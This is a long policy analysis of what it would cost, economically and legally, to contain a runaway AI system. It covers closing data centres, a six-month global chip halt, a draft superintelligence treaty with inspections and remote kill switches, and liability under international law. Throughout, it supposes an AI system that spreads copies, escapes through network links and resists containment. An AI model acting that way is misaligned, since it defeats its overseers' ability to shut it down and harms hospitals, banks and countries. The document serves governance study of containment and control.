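The American government would want speed and secrecy. It might also want to capture a copy for study, as some of the RAND players did, and to keep the model's files away from China. It could be tempted to send in software without asking the host state. If the host objected afterwards, American lawyers might plead necessity, but that would not repair any damage the software had done, such as deleting patient records.

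China would want the system stopped if it threatened Chinese networks, but would first want to know whether the system really was a runaway. A secret American project in a third country could look much the same from outside, and Washington would deny running one in either case. If Beijing did not believe the denial, the logic of MAIM would favour sabotage. Chinese inspectors could establish whether the system was a runaway, but Washington would be reluctant to give them access to the model's files. Meanwhile, Chinese cloud companies could offer to host the hospitals' systems.

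| Measure | Host country | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the hospitals and bank, then close the building | Best outcome | Three more days of losses, and a risk that the system escapes | Acceptable if the system is not attacking China |
| Cut the building's outside links at once but leave the power on | Tolerable if the hospitals have a direct local line; the bank loses foreign payments | Stops most of the harm, but the system is still there | Acceptable, especially if inspectors can check |
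| Covert American software | A violation of its sovereignty, with a risk to patient records | Fast and needs no permission | Hard to tell from spying or an attack |
| A missile or drone strike | Worst outcome: deaths and permanent loss of data | A last resort that may miss other copies | An alarming precedent that it might later copy |

Cutting the outside links is probably the best compromise. It would end most of the American losses on the first day and give the engineers time to move the hospitals. It is not safe, because the system could try to escape through the hospitals' line. Someone would have to watch that line closely, or the hospitals would have to work from paper for a few hours.

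The host could improve every option by preparing in advance. If the hospitals and the bank already kept up-to-date copies at another site, the move might take one day instead of three. An immediate closure would then cost the host $10 million instead of $30 million, and waiting for the move would cost the Americans $50 million instead of $150 million.

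## A long halt to AI computing and its effect on supply chains

If investigators kept finding copies of a runaway AI system in new places, governments might shut down most advanced AI chips and ban deliveries of new ones for six months. This would affect the companies that make chips, whereas closing one data centre for three days costs its customers money but hardly affects chipmakers. No government has tried such a halt, so the best evidence about its side-effects comes from trade statistics, estimates of who holds the world's chips, and forecasts of what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI.

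### Why six months differ from three days

An advanced chip takes months to make, so orders would survive a brief shutdown. In a six-month halt, companies that cannot switch on the chips they own would stop paying for more, and the firms that sell memory, machines and chemicals would then lose orders too.

A general halt also changes which users lose most. In the formula for lost services, the hypothetical State A lost only $20 million a day when one system stopped, because its firms could switch to a competitor's model. A general halt would stop that model too. If all of State A's $100 million of daily AI-supported output relied on the halted chips and users could replace only 10% of it, State A would lose $90 million a day. State B, which already had poor substitutes, would still lose $36 million a day. The largest user would then lose the most, although people would find ways to work without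 AI as the months passed.

Closing only the biggest sites would not achieve such a halt. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large AI data centres open or under construction in July. Together they account for roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. The rest is in smaller sites, some of which also serve ordinary businesses. Exempting hospitals would reduce the harm, but the system could hide in any exempt data centre.

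The world would also forgo half a year of growth. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, adding no chips for six months would leave the world with about 55% of the capacity it would otherwise have had (1 ÷ √3.3). Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that pace, the figure would be 63%. Some people would consider this delay a benefit. Others, including Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), would see a strategic loss. *The Compute Coalition* argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to get ahead.

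### Where the computing power is

The American government could stop more chips than any other, but how many more depends on what one counts. Epoch AI estimates that, by location, 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The estimate is based mainly on customs records. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report, nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, where the processor is joined to its memory, so shipments from there are a good guide to where the chips go next. Epoch AI adds the chips that China makes itself. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but it relies more on weaker chips.

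Customs records may show where a chip was first shipped but not where it ended up. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. It has estimated the smuggling in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains and from evidence of dealers reselling them in China. The two ranges overlap substantially, and the central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Inspectors who relied on sales records to enforce a halt would therefore miss many chips.

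Epoch AI's figure of 71% for five American companies comes from a separate count by ownership, which tracks who bought chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, wherever the buyers installed them. By the same count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. The gap between China's 10% by location and 5% by ownership does not measure foreign-owned chips in China, because the two estimates use different methods and end dates.

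The owner is often not the user either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing power five leading developers use, and Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably goes to others. The estimates do not show where the developers' customers live.

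| Question | Estimate | What it tells officials planning a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | United States 72%, China about 10%, of computing power acquired since 2022 | Which government could send someone into the building |
| Who owns them? | Five American companies 71%, Chinese companies just over 5%, at the end of 2025 | Which companies would have to obey an order |
| Which developers use them? | Most probably go to users other than the leading developers | Whose work would stop |
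| Where are the final customers? | Outside the scope of these estimates | Which countries would lose services |

Osmonbekov quotes a Stanford figure of 90% for the share of computing power that the United States and China "control", while Epoch's figures, which go by location, give 82%. The difference may depend largely on what control means. For example, an American-owned data centre in Malaysia might rent its chips to a Chinese developer with customers in Germany. Malaysia could close the building, and Washington could order its owner to switch off the chips. Either way the German customers would lose the service, though neither estimate would count any of the chips as German.

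### The supply chain from Taiwan to the Gulf

The same distinction applies to the companies that make AI hardware. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 137 inputs to AI across 47 countries and territories, and records separately where a supplier has its headquarters and where the work takes place. Swiss companies supply nine of these inputs, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four involve production in Vietnam. A halt could therefore mean lost profits for Switzerland and lost jobs for Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that hosting a supplier's headquarters or its production does not by itself give a government control.

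Four US companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of the chips that a halt would affect. In 2025 they used more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and more than 90% of the most advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. A six-month ban would leave the specialised memory and packaging lines with almost no work, while most advanced processor lines could continue making chips for phones and computers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the ban would hold back about 1.6 million of Google's chips alone. World capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so up to about $500 billion would fall within the six months, though builders could finish some data centres before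 the chips arrived.

Taiwan exported $640.75 billion of goods in 2025, 34.9% more than the year before, according to Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Hit Record High in November*. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that electronic components, together with communications and audiovisual equipment, made up about 75% of exports that September. That share overstates dependence on AI because it includes parts for ordinary electronics. Communications and audiovisual equipment alone, where graphics cards and servers led the growth, made up a little over a third of exports. The United States bought 34.2% of Taiwan's exports that October, more than China did, according to a second Taipei Times (2025) article. Growth was uneven even during the boom, falling from 69.9% year on year in January 2026 to 20.6% in February, according to Trading Economics' *Taiwan Exports Surge to Record High in October*.

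**Memory chips from South Korea.** Chips made up $32.83 billion, or 38%, of South Korea's $86.13 billion of exports in March 2026, according to Trading Economics' *South Korea Exports Rise More than Expected*. AMRO (2026), an economic research body for East and Southeast Asia, estimates that the chip industry and the businesses around it made up 7% to 8% of the country's GDP in 2025. About two-thirds of the country's chip exports are memory, and a few firms dominate the business. AMRO was already worried about how booms and busts affect jobs and tax revenue.

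The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) suggests that the world's need for these machines might even deter a war over Taiwan. But a country can control a choke point in the supply chain without getting most of its income from AI. The machines also make chips for phones and cars, so the AI share of Dutch exports is hard to isolate. Orders for new machines could still fall faster than chip production, because a factory buys another machine only when it expects to produce more. Radar Digital's *AI chips in the US* reports that ASML was forecasting supply constraints in October 2026. If customers are already waiting for machines, the first months of a halt might only shorten the queue.

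**Materials and equipment from Japan.** Liu and Turobov found that Japanese companies work at many stages of the chain but supply only a few inputs at each. Equipment makers would probably suffer first, because their sales depend on chip factories expanding, while chemical makers sell to any factory that is running. The AI share of these exports is even harder to establish than the share for Dutch exports, because customs records show that chemicals are going to a Taiwanese factory but not whether the factory will use them for AI chips or other chips.

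More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Rare earths also go into electric motors and wind turbines, so Chinese mines would probably lose few sales from a halt to AI chips. China's factories have more to lose. Worldwide exports of "AI-enabling" goods totaled $3.8 trillion in 2025, according to a study by the insurer Allianz Trade described in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. China's 18% share would be about $680 billion, though the category is very broad and includes semiconductors and computing equipment of all kinds.

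Chipmaking minerals would matter more after the halt, when chipmakers all tried to increase production at once. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends mineral reserves and pre-approved second suppliers to reduce China's leverage over the American chip industry. Pax Silica has a similar aim. Without such reserves, China could influence how fast other countries recovered.

In a halt, the Gulf states could lose money both on the data centres they are building at home and on their investments in AI companies abroad. An estimate based only on data-centre construction would miss the second loss. The war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz would also leave them less able to absorb these losses. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026, and those of Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar by more than 10%, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast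 to 3.1 pct* (2026). Epoch AI thinks a long crisis in the strait could disrupt Gulf investment in AI even without a halt. A government short of oil income would find it harder to pay for an empty data centre for six months.

### What a fall in AI investment would do

The IMF has modelled a related event, a moderate fall in AI share prices combined with tighter credit. Its *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (January 2026) cites this scenario, in which world growth drops by about 0.4 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 3.1% growth that the IMF forecast for 2026 in October 2025 leaves 2.7%, which would be a slowdown rather than a world recession.

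The IMF had some reason to model a moderate fall, since it estimated that American shares as a whole were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom. It also warned that investment in technology could decline more sharply. Its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* still listed a fall in financial markets among the main risks.

The 0.4 points are a world average, and the losses would be uneven. Only 32 economies now produce 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in the April forecast. The strongest have close ties to AI hardware and little exposure to expensive energy. A fall in investment would therefore quickly reduce exports from South Korea and Taiwan. Part of the loss would spread to Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that sell them materials and machines.

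The United States would lose investment and stock market wealth. Its economy is growing at 2.3%, partly because of technology investment. But American companies import much of their AI hardware, so some of the lost production would be in Asia. The euro area would lose fewer orders, but with forecast growth of only 1.1%, it has less room to absorb a financial shock. Many low-income countries sell little to the AI industry, but tighter credit would make their already high import bills and weak currencies harder to manage.

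These regional effects follow from each economy's sources of income and are not an IMF forecast of a crash. According to Kurtenbach, the October forecasts already assume that the AI boom will moderate, so some slowing of orders would be expected. Athanasios Vamvakidis, an IMF deputy director, listed rising bond yields and cyberthreats to the financial system alongside a fall in AI shares. He was describing separate risks, but a runaway AI system that attacked banks could cause all three in the same week.

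### How a forced halt differs from a market correction

In a market correction, investors decide that AI companies are worth less than they paid, but the chips keep running. If the chips' owners are desperate for customers, rental prices fall, and a hospital or a small software firm may get AI more cheaply. In a forced halt, users lose the service at the same time as suppliers lose their orders. This would hurt both the states that depend on AI and the states that supply the industry, and a country like South Korea, which does both, would suffer both losses.

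A halt might also be easier to recover from because customers would still want the product, and delayed orders could return as soon as the ban ended. But the event that caused the halt would have frightened people. Insurers might refuse to cover AI systems, and regulators might require expensive changes to chips that factories had already made. The halt could easily set off a market correction of its own, so its effect could exceed the IMF's 0.4 points.

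Interest rate cuts would also help less than they do after a crash, when cheaper borrowing can encourage companies to invest again. Cheaper loans cannot restart a chip that the law requires to stay off, though they could keep its owner solvent. Owners would need that help, since the IMF is already worried about AI-related borrowing, and interest is due whether or not a data centre is earning anything. The idle hardware would also age, and if a chip has a useful life of five years, a six-month halt would waste a tenth of it.

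Much of the damage to suppliers would depend on whether they believed the end date. A memory chip maker that knows the halt will last exactly six months can keep its staff, maintain its machines and build up some stock. If officials renew the ban one month at a time, the same company may dismiss workers or cancel an expansion, which could take years to reverse. Governments would find it hard to promise a firm date during containment, because investigators cannot know when they will find the last copy of the AI system. A government could reduce the damage by guaranteeing suppliers' loans for the full six months, even if it hoped to lift the ban sooner.

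### An example: South Korea's chip exports

South Korea is a useful example because it publishes chip exports separately and quickly. The calculation below rests on six assumptions:

- Without the halt, chip exports would continue at the pace of January to April 2026. They came to $110.4 billion in those four months, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Semiconductor*, or $27.6 billion a month and $165.6 billion over six months.
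- Memory makes up two-thirds of chip exports, as in AMRO's estimate.
- Half of the exported memory goes into AI computers. This is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.
- None of South Korea's other chip exports go into AI computers.
- The ban stops all AI memory from the first day, and exporters cannot sell any of it to other buyers.
- The price and quantity of every other export stay the same.

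AI memory is then one-third of chip exports (2/3 × 1/2), and the lost income is $165.6 billion × 1/3, or $55.2 billion. Chips were 38% of the country's goods exports in March, so it would lose about 13% of its income from goods exports while the halt lasted.

The last assumption is probably too optimistic. The AI boom has helped raise memory prices, and without AI customers, manufacturers would compete to sell memory for phones and laptops. If the price of all other exported chips fell by 20%, South Korea would lose another $22.1 billion.

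| Share of memory that goes into AI | Price of other chips | Lost income over six months | Share of all goods exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Unchanged | $55.2 billion | 13% |
| Half | 20% lower | $77.3 billion | 18% |
| Three-quarters | Unchanged | $82.8 billion | 19% |
| Three-quarters | 20% lower | $99.4 billion | 23% |

By comparison, a three-day shutdown would delay at most about $0.9 billion of AI memory under the first set of assumptions. Even that delay is unlikely, because nobody would have banned deliveries.

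The starting figure may be low. Chip exports rose 169.6% in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Lee touts record-high exports after surpassing 2025 annual record* (2026), and were above $30 billion a month by March. But part of the loss from lower exports would fall on foreign suppliers rather than on South Korea's national income, because South Korean manufacturers would buy fewer foreign materials and machines.

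South Korea would also recover some of the lost income. If buyers later placed half of the missed AI orders at the old price, it would regain $27.6 billion, half of its loss in the first case, though this would do little for a small supplier that had closed in the fourth month.

### Who might gain

Buyers of ordinary memory would gain first. In the second case, phone and laptop makers, perhaps their customers, and others save the $22.1 billion that South Korea loses through lower prices. Countries that import electronics and make no chips could gain slightly from these lower prices, even if they lost AI services.

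States that make their own AI chips would gain only if they stayed outside the halt. If the United States alone switched off every AI chip on its territory, China's share of the computing power still running would rise from about 10% to 36% (10 ÷ 28), based on Epoch's location figures. American officials would find that hard to accept, which is a strong reason to prefer a negotiated halt. The runaway system might also move to the chips that were still on.

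China could not easily use the six months to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. A ban on shipping AI memory would therefore restrict Huawei too, unless Chinese manufacturers could replace the foreign supply. China's existing data centres are also small by American standards. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

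Open-weight models would help their holders less in a halt than when a company withdraws a hosted model, because the holders would still have the files but might have no hardware to run them on. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that many users of Chinese models also depend on American hardware. People would fare best if their models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or an older server that the ban did not cover. A clinic that had prepared such a model could keep its AI service when a much richer hospital lost its own.

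Other electricity users would benefit as soon as the data centres shut down. A site that draws one gigawatt uses up to 4.4 terawatt-hours in six months, worth about $220 million at an assumed wholesale price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Households and factories on the same grid might pay less for power, but power companies that had built plants to supply the data centre would lose its business.

Little of this gain would reach other countries. Electricity saved in Virginia could not power a clinic in Kenya or compensate a memory-chip maker in South Korea. But if American power stations burned less gas, exporters with spare terminal capacity could sell more of it abroad. With energy prices as high as they were in 2026, the poorest importing countries could use the extra gas, though wealthier buyers might outbid them.

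## Treaties and legal rules on who pays

No treaty yet settles who should pay when one country stops an AI system and other countries suffer losses as a result. A South Korean memory-chip maker that lost six months of orders, or a Kenyan clinic that lost its cloud service, would need its government to negotiate a payment afterwards or find a basis for a claim in general international law.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, possibly for decades. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium, based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical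 weapons. The newer draft aims at prevention rather than containment, but it would give governments a register of large chip clusters and inspectors inside them, both of which would be very useful to officials searching for a runaway system.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft treaty would ban developers from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of the number DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Further training of an existing model would have to stay below 10²³. A developer planning a run of more than 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

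Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have 120 days to put them in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to comply. The number comes from how long training takes:

training time = operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Sixteen H100 chips running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore pass the lower limit but would find it impractical to pass the upper one.

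Inspectors would visit declared facilities, monitor them with cameras and measure their power use. They could rerun a sample of the chips' work to check whether the owner had described it truthfully. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The checks could also include a device that lets the treaty's Executive Council disable chips remotely.

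The Council would initially have two members, the United States and China, and would act only when both agreed. Together they could switch off a data centre in India, even though India would have no vote. This power would be useful for containing a runaway system, but it would also be the kind of kill switch that European politicians complained about after the June suspension, except that two foreign governments would control it instead of one.

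The draft's limits on training would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models were being tested, not trained, at the time. The draft lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, when they thought existing systems were probably not capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that governments will need more invasive controls once a model is dangerous just to run.

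### Enforcement, and what members get in return

If the Council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or demand that a member give up chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, including in a country that had never joined. That member would have to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", publish its reasons and stop once the threat was over. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

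The draft has no clause on compensating a hospital whose records burned in such an attack. The Council could review the attack afterwards, but its decisions need consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

In return for accepting the limits, members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, while non-members could hardly buy any. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for existing models. The treaty body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars from the training limits. Scher and colleagues also list greater security as a benefit of membership and suggest sanctions for states that remain reluctant.

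The draft does not compensate states for lost income. American owners might get some compensation under the US constitution, which requires fair payment when the government takes private property. A South Korean supplier would have no such claim for a cancelled order. Scher and colleagues give more attention to scientists who lose their work, and cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons researchers in peaceful jobs. A similar programme for chip-exporting countries would cost far more, since South Korea's loss in the six-month example was at least $55 billion.

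Leaving would also be expensive. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If South Korea left, it could lose the factories that make more than a third of its goods exports.

### Whether a halt is worth its cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They do not quantify these drawbacks. They defend the plan by arguing that many experts see around a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, and that nuclear regulators and others already take strict precautions against far smaller risks.

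With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected 800 million deaths. If a halt cut that chance by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million lives, which could justify very large economic losses. The argument for a halt therefore depends less on its economic cost than on whether the 10% estimate is roughly right and whether a halt would reduce the risk, which it might not if only cautious countries obeyed.

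A state could join a treaty and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did when it expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. By the formula above, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

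The 10²⁴ figure is below the level of leading models in 2025, and the same cluster would need more than three years to do a hundred times as much. But better algorithms could make that much computing unnecessary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a hundredfold reduction would take a little over four years. This is why they would also ban research into more efficient training, although they call such bans "normally a bad idea".

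The governments that would have to lead the halt show little interest in it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Scher and colleagues accept that political will is missing and suggest starting with hotlines and information sharing.

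Other countries have reason to fear permanent American and Chinese dominance. India has never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it permanently divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The halt treaty borrows from that model, and the Council could amend it for every member without these other countries' votes. Scher and colleagues reply that this reflects who already holds power over AI, that a small Council can act quickly, and that other states could join it later. They are right about who holds power, but a government such as Brazil's might still prefer not to make that imbalance law. The United States and China would, however, be giving up the most advanced AI industries.

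For poorer countries, the larger worry may be lost development. More than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese-led UN resolution in 2024 on helping developing countries build up their AI. Under the halt, a clinic could keep today's models and get new specialised tools, but not a better general model that might have done the work of a doctor it lacks. The country could hardly start a chip industry, because any purchase of AI chip-making equipment would need approval from both Washington and Beijing.

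### When an emergency excuses the harm

Without a special treaty, a government that wanted compensation for a shutdown would first have to identify a rule that the host state had broken. A state that tells its own company to stop selling a service normally breaches no duty to the customers' governments. It would need a legal excuse only if it had promised access in a treaty, seized a foreign-owned data centre that an investment treaty protects, or sent software into computers abroad without permission.

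The most relevant excuse is necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has accepted these conditions as customary law, which binds states without their signature. A state can plead necessity only if:

- a grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest
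- breaking its obligation is the only way to protect that interest
- doing so does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole
- the obligation itself does not rule out the plea
- the state has not contributed to the emergency.

The state making the plea has to prove it. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. But the plea fails if a lawful method was available, even a more expensive one. In the earlier example of a shared data centre, American officials could not justify using secret software only by pointing out that waiting for the hospitals to move would cost $150 million.

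A state that pleads necessity must also weigh the interests on both sides reasonably, not only from its own point of view. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let an American official ignore losses in foreign hospitals when issuing an order. If that order broke a treaty, the United States would have to take those losses into account when pleading necessity.

The Commission's closest example to containment is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other attempts to deal with the spill failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The case was easier than an AI shutdown because everyone could see the oil, the ship was already a wreck, and no hospital depended on it.

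Necessity would not excuse a missile strike on a data centre, because separate rules govern the use of force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, which they say may require pre-emptive action. The UN Charter preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many states deny that it covers a threat that is still developing. Members of the halt treaty would have agreed to tolerate such strikes, but under the Commission's rules their consent could not excuse a wrong done to a state that had not joined.

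### A host state that licensed the system

A state that contributed to the danger cannot plead necessity, which could matter most for a host state that had licensed the system it later shut down. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube, partly because Hungary had "helped, by act or omission" to create the situation. The Commission adds that the contribution must be substantial, not incidental.

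Granting a routine licence after honest testing might count as incidental. A government's role would be harder to call incidental if it had waived the tests, ignored a warning or paid for the system's development. American officials helped to test Fable 5, and if a model escaped after such help, foreign lawyers would certainly cite it. A government could not protect itself by refusing to examine a system, since omissions count as well. No international court has yet applied the rule to an AI licence.

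If the host lost the plea, it would have acted wrongfully and would owe compensation, though that would not mean it should have left the system running. Oyarzabal (2026) notes that compensation covers any damage that can be assessed financially, but not an affront to a state's dignity.

Even if the plea of necessity succeeded, the host might still have to pay. Article 27 leaves open "the question of compensation for any material loss". Hungary accepted that necessity would not release it from compensating its partner. Tribunals have disagreed about this, even over the same emergency. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, one tribunal found that the country had contributed substantially to its own crisis, and added that even a valid plea would not remove the duty to compensate the American investor CMS. Another tribunal accepted Argentina's defence against LG&E, also an American investor,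 and left the company to bear its losses from the worst period.

A host state facing a real emergency would probably shut the system down first and argue about who pays afterward. That is the right order if lives are at stake. But a small country could wait years for a judgment, and many states do not accept the court's jurisdiction over such disputes.

### Sharing losses when nobody broke a rule

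A second set of rules, the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), covers lawful but hazardous activities that cause significant damage across a border. Under these principles, victims should receive prompt and adequate compensation, mainly from the operator, without having to prove that the operator was careless. If the operator cannot pay enough, an industry or state fund should contribute.

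These principles are not binding. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only took note of them.

The principles would also fit a runaway AI system badly. The damage must result from the physical consequences of the activity, so they might cover a system that wrecked a foreign water plant but not one that emptied bank accounts. They define the operator as whoever is in command or control when the incident occurs, and a developer could contest liability by arguing that nobody was. That argument should fail, because the International Law Commission also explains that liability can fall on whoever supervises an activity and benefits from it.

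Losses from the shutdown itself would be even harder to recover. The principles exclude harm from a state's trade or economic policies, and that exclusion might cover an export order like Lutnick's. They count the cost of reasonable response measures as damage, so a foreign hospital could perhaps claim for moving its records away from an infected data centre, but probably not for the operations it cancelled after the host closed an uninfected one.

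A future agreement on AI could cover such losses explicitly and cap a developer's liability at, say, $140 million. In the first section's example, State A lost $20 million a day and State B $36 million, so a ten-day shutdown would cost them $560 million. The developer would cover a quarter of each state's loss, paying $50 million to State A and $90 million to State B. A fund would have to provide the remaining $420 million to pay both in full. Without a fund, State B would bear $270 million of a loss it had no part in causing.

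### Trade law protects sellers better than buyers

The World Trade Organization's agreement on services mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell into a country. It has no general rule that a country must let its own companies serve customers abroad, so an AI cut-off like the one in June may not breach it. The agreement on goods does ban most export restrictions, so a government that stopped chip shipments would need to rely on an exception.

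Both agreements let a government do what it "considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Russia used this exception in a dispute with Ukraine, and in 2019 a panel ruled that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. The panel's examples were armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state. A runaway system attacking several countries could plausibly qualify, but an accident inside one company's servers probably would not. In that case, the company's government could use the separate exceptions for protecting life and health.

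Those exceptions suit a safety measure better, but they don't cover measures that discriminate arbitrarily between countries. A government that stopped chip exports to everyone could defend the ban more easily than one that soon resumed sales to a few favoured countries.

A country that lost its chip supply would probably gain little from a WTO complaint. When a WTO panel rejected the American security defence for steel tariffs in 2022, the United States blocked the ruling by appealing to a body that has lacked the judges to hear cases since 2019. Even a successful case normally leads to removal of the restriction or permission to retaliate, not compensation for past losses. A six-month halt in supply would probably end before the panel issued its report.

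### What happened when South Africa reported Omicron

International health law already covers governments that harm other countries while trying to protect their own people. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must report a potential international emergency to the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing it. Other states may go further than the WHO recommends, but Article 43 requires them to base any extra measures on scientific evidence and keep them no more restrictive than necessary. A state whose measures seriously disrupt travel or trade must tell the WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons. It must review the measures within three months, and an affected state can ask for consultations.

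South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021. Two days later Britain halted flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight southern African countries. The WHO advised against blanket bans, partly because they could discourage countries from reporting. South Africa's foreign ministry said the country was being punished for being good at detecting variants. Scientists there warned that the flight bans could leave them without the chemicals they needed to study Omicron.

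Dutch officials then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it, so the variant was already in Europe when the bans singled out the region that had detected it. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month. The regulations gave South Africa no compensation and no way to force either government to justify itself in court.

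Governments could copy Article 43 for AI quite easily. A host state could shut a system down at once and send its evidence to affected countries two days later, so the duty would not delay urgent action. But the response to Omicron shows that a duty to give reasons offers weak protection when states face no consequences for giving poor reasons.

### Why a state might hide an AI incident

After the Omicron bans, a government that discovered a runaway system in one of its data centres could reasonably fear for its whole cloud industry. Other states might block its networks or stop its chip deliveries, even if an American company had built the system. If the government thinks only about its own losses, it will report when:

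cost of reporting < chance of discovery × cost if others discover it

Suppose a government expects foreign restrictions to cost it $100 million if it reports a runaway AI system. If it says nothing, there is a 40% chance that other states will find out and impose restrictions that cost it $150 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $60 million, so the government keeps quiet. If a fund covered half the cost of restrictions for states that reported promptly, reporting would cost $50 million and become the better choice. Better detection could have the same effect without a fund, since a 70% chance of discovery would raise the expected cost of silence to $105 million, above the $100 million cost of reporting.

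The sum leaves out the damage the system could do at home while the government waits, which is a strong reason to ask for help. It also leaves out officials' doubt about whether they have a runaway system. If they are only half sure, they could easily wait for more evidence, and the system could use that time to spread.

Companies face a similar choice about whether to report. Amazon's report of a jailbreak in June led to Anthropic's newest models going offline for everyone, so a company that finds a flaw in its own model may hesitate to tell the government. The EU's reporting duty is meant to prevent this, but a Commission official still has to learn that an incident happened.

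### What payment or guaranteed access could change

A payment fund would reduce the incentive to stay silent about an incident. Like the emergency supplies that Gruetzemacher recommends, it might also make a necessary shutdown easier to order, because a minister would have one less reason to hesitate knowing that foreign hospitals would receive money within a week. The money would have to arrive quickly, because a clinic that needs a substitute service immediately cannot wait years for a court judgment.

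Compensation can also make people careless. If a fund paid for every shutdown, host states might license risky systems more freely, and hospitals might not keep backups. A better fund would charge developers according to the risk of their systems, refuse to reimburse host states that ignored warnings, and pay more to users who kept a working substitute.

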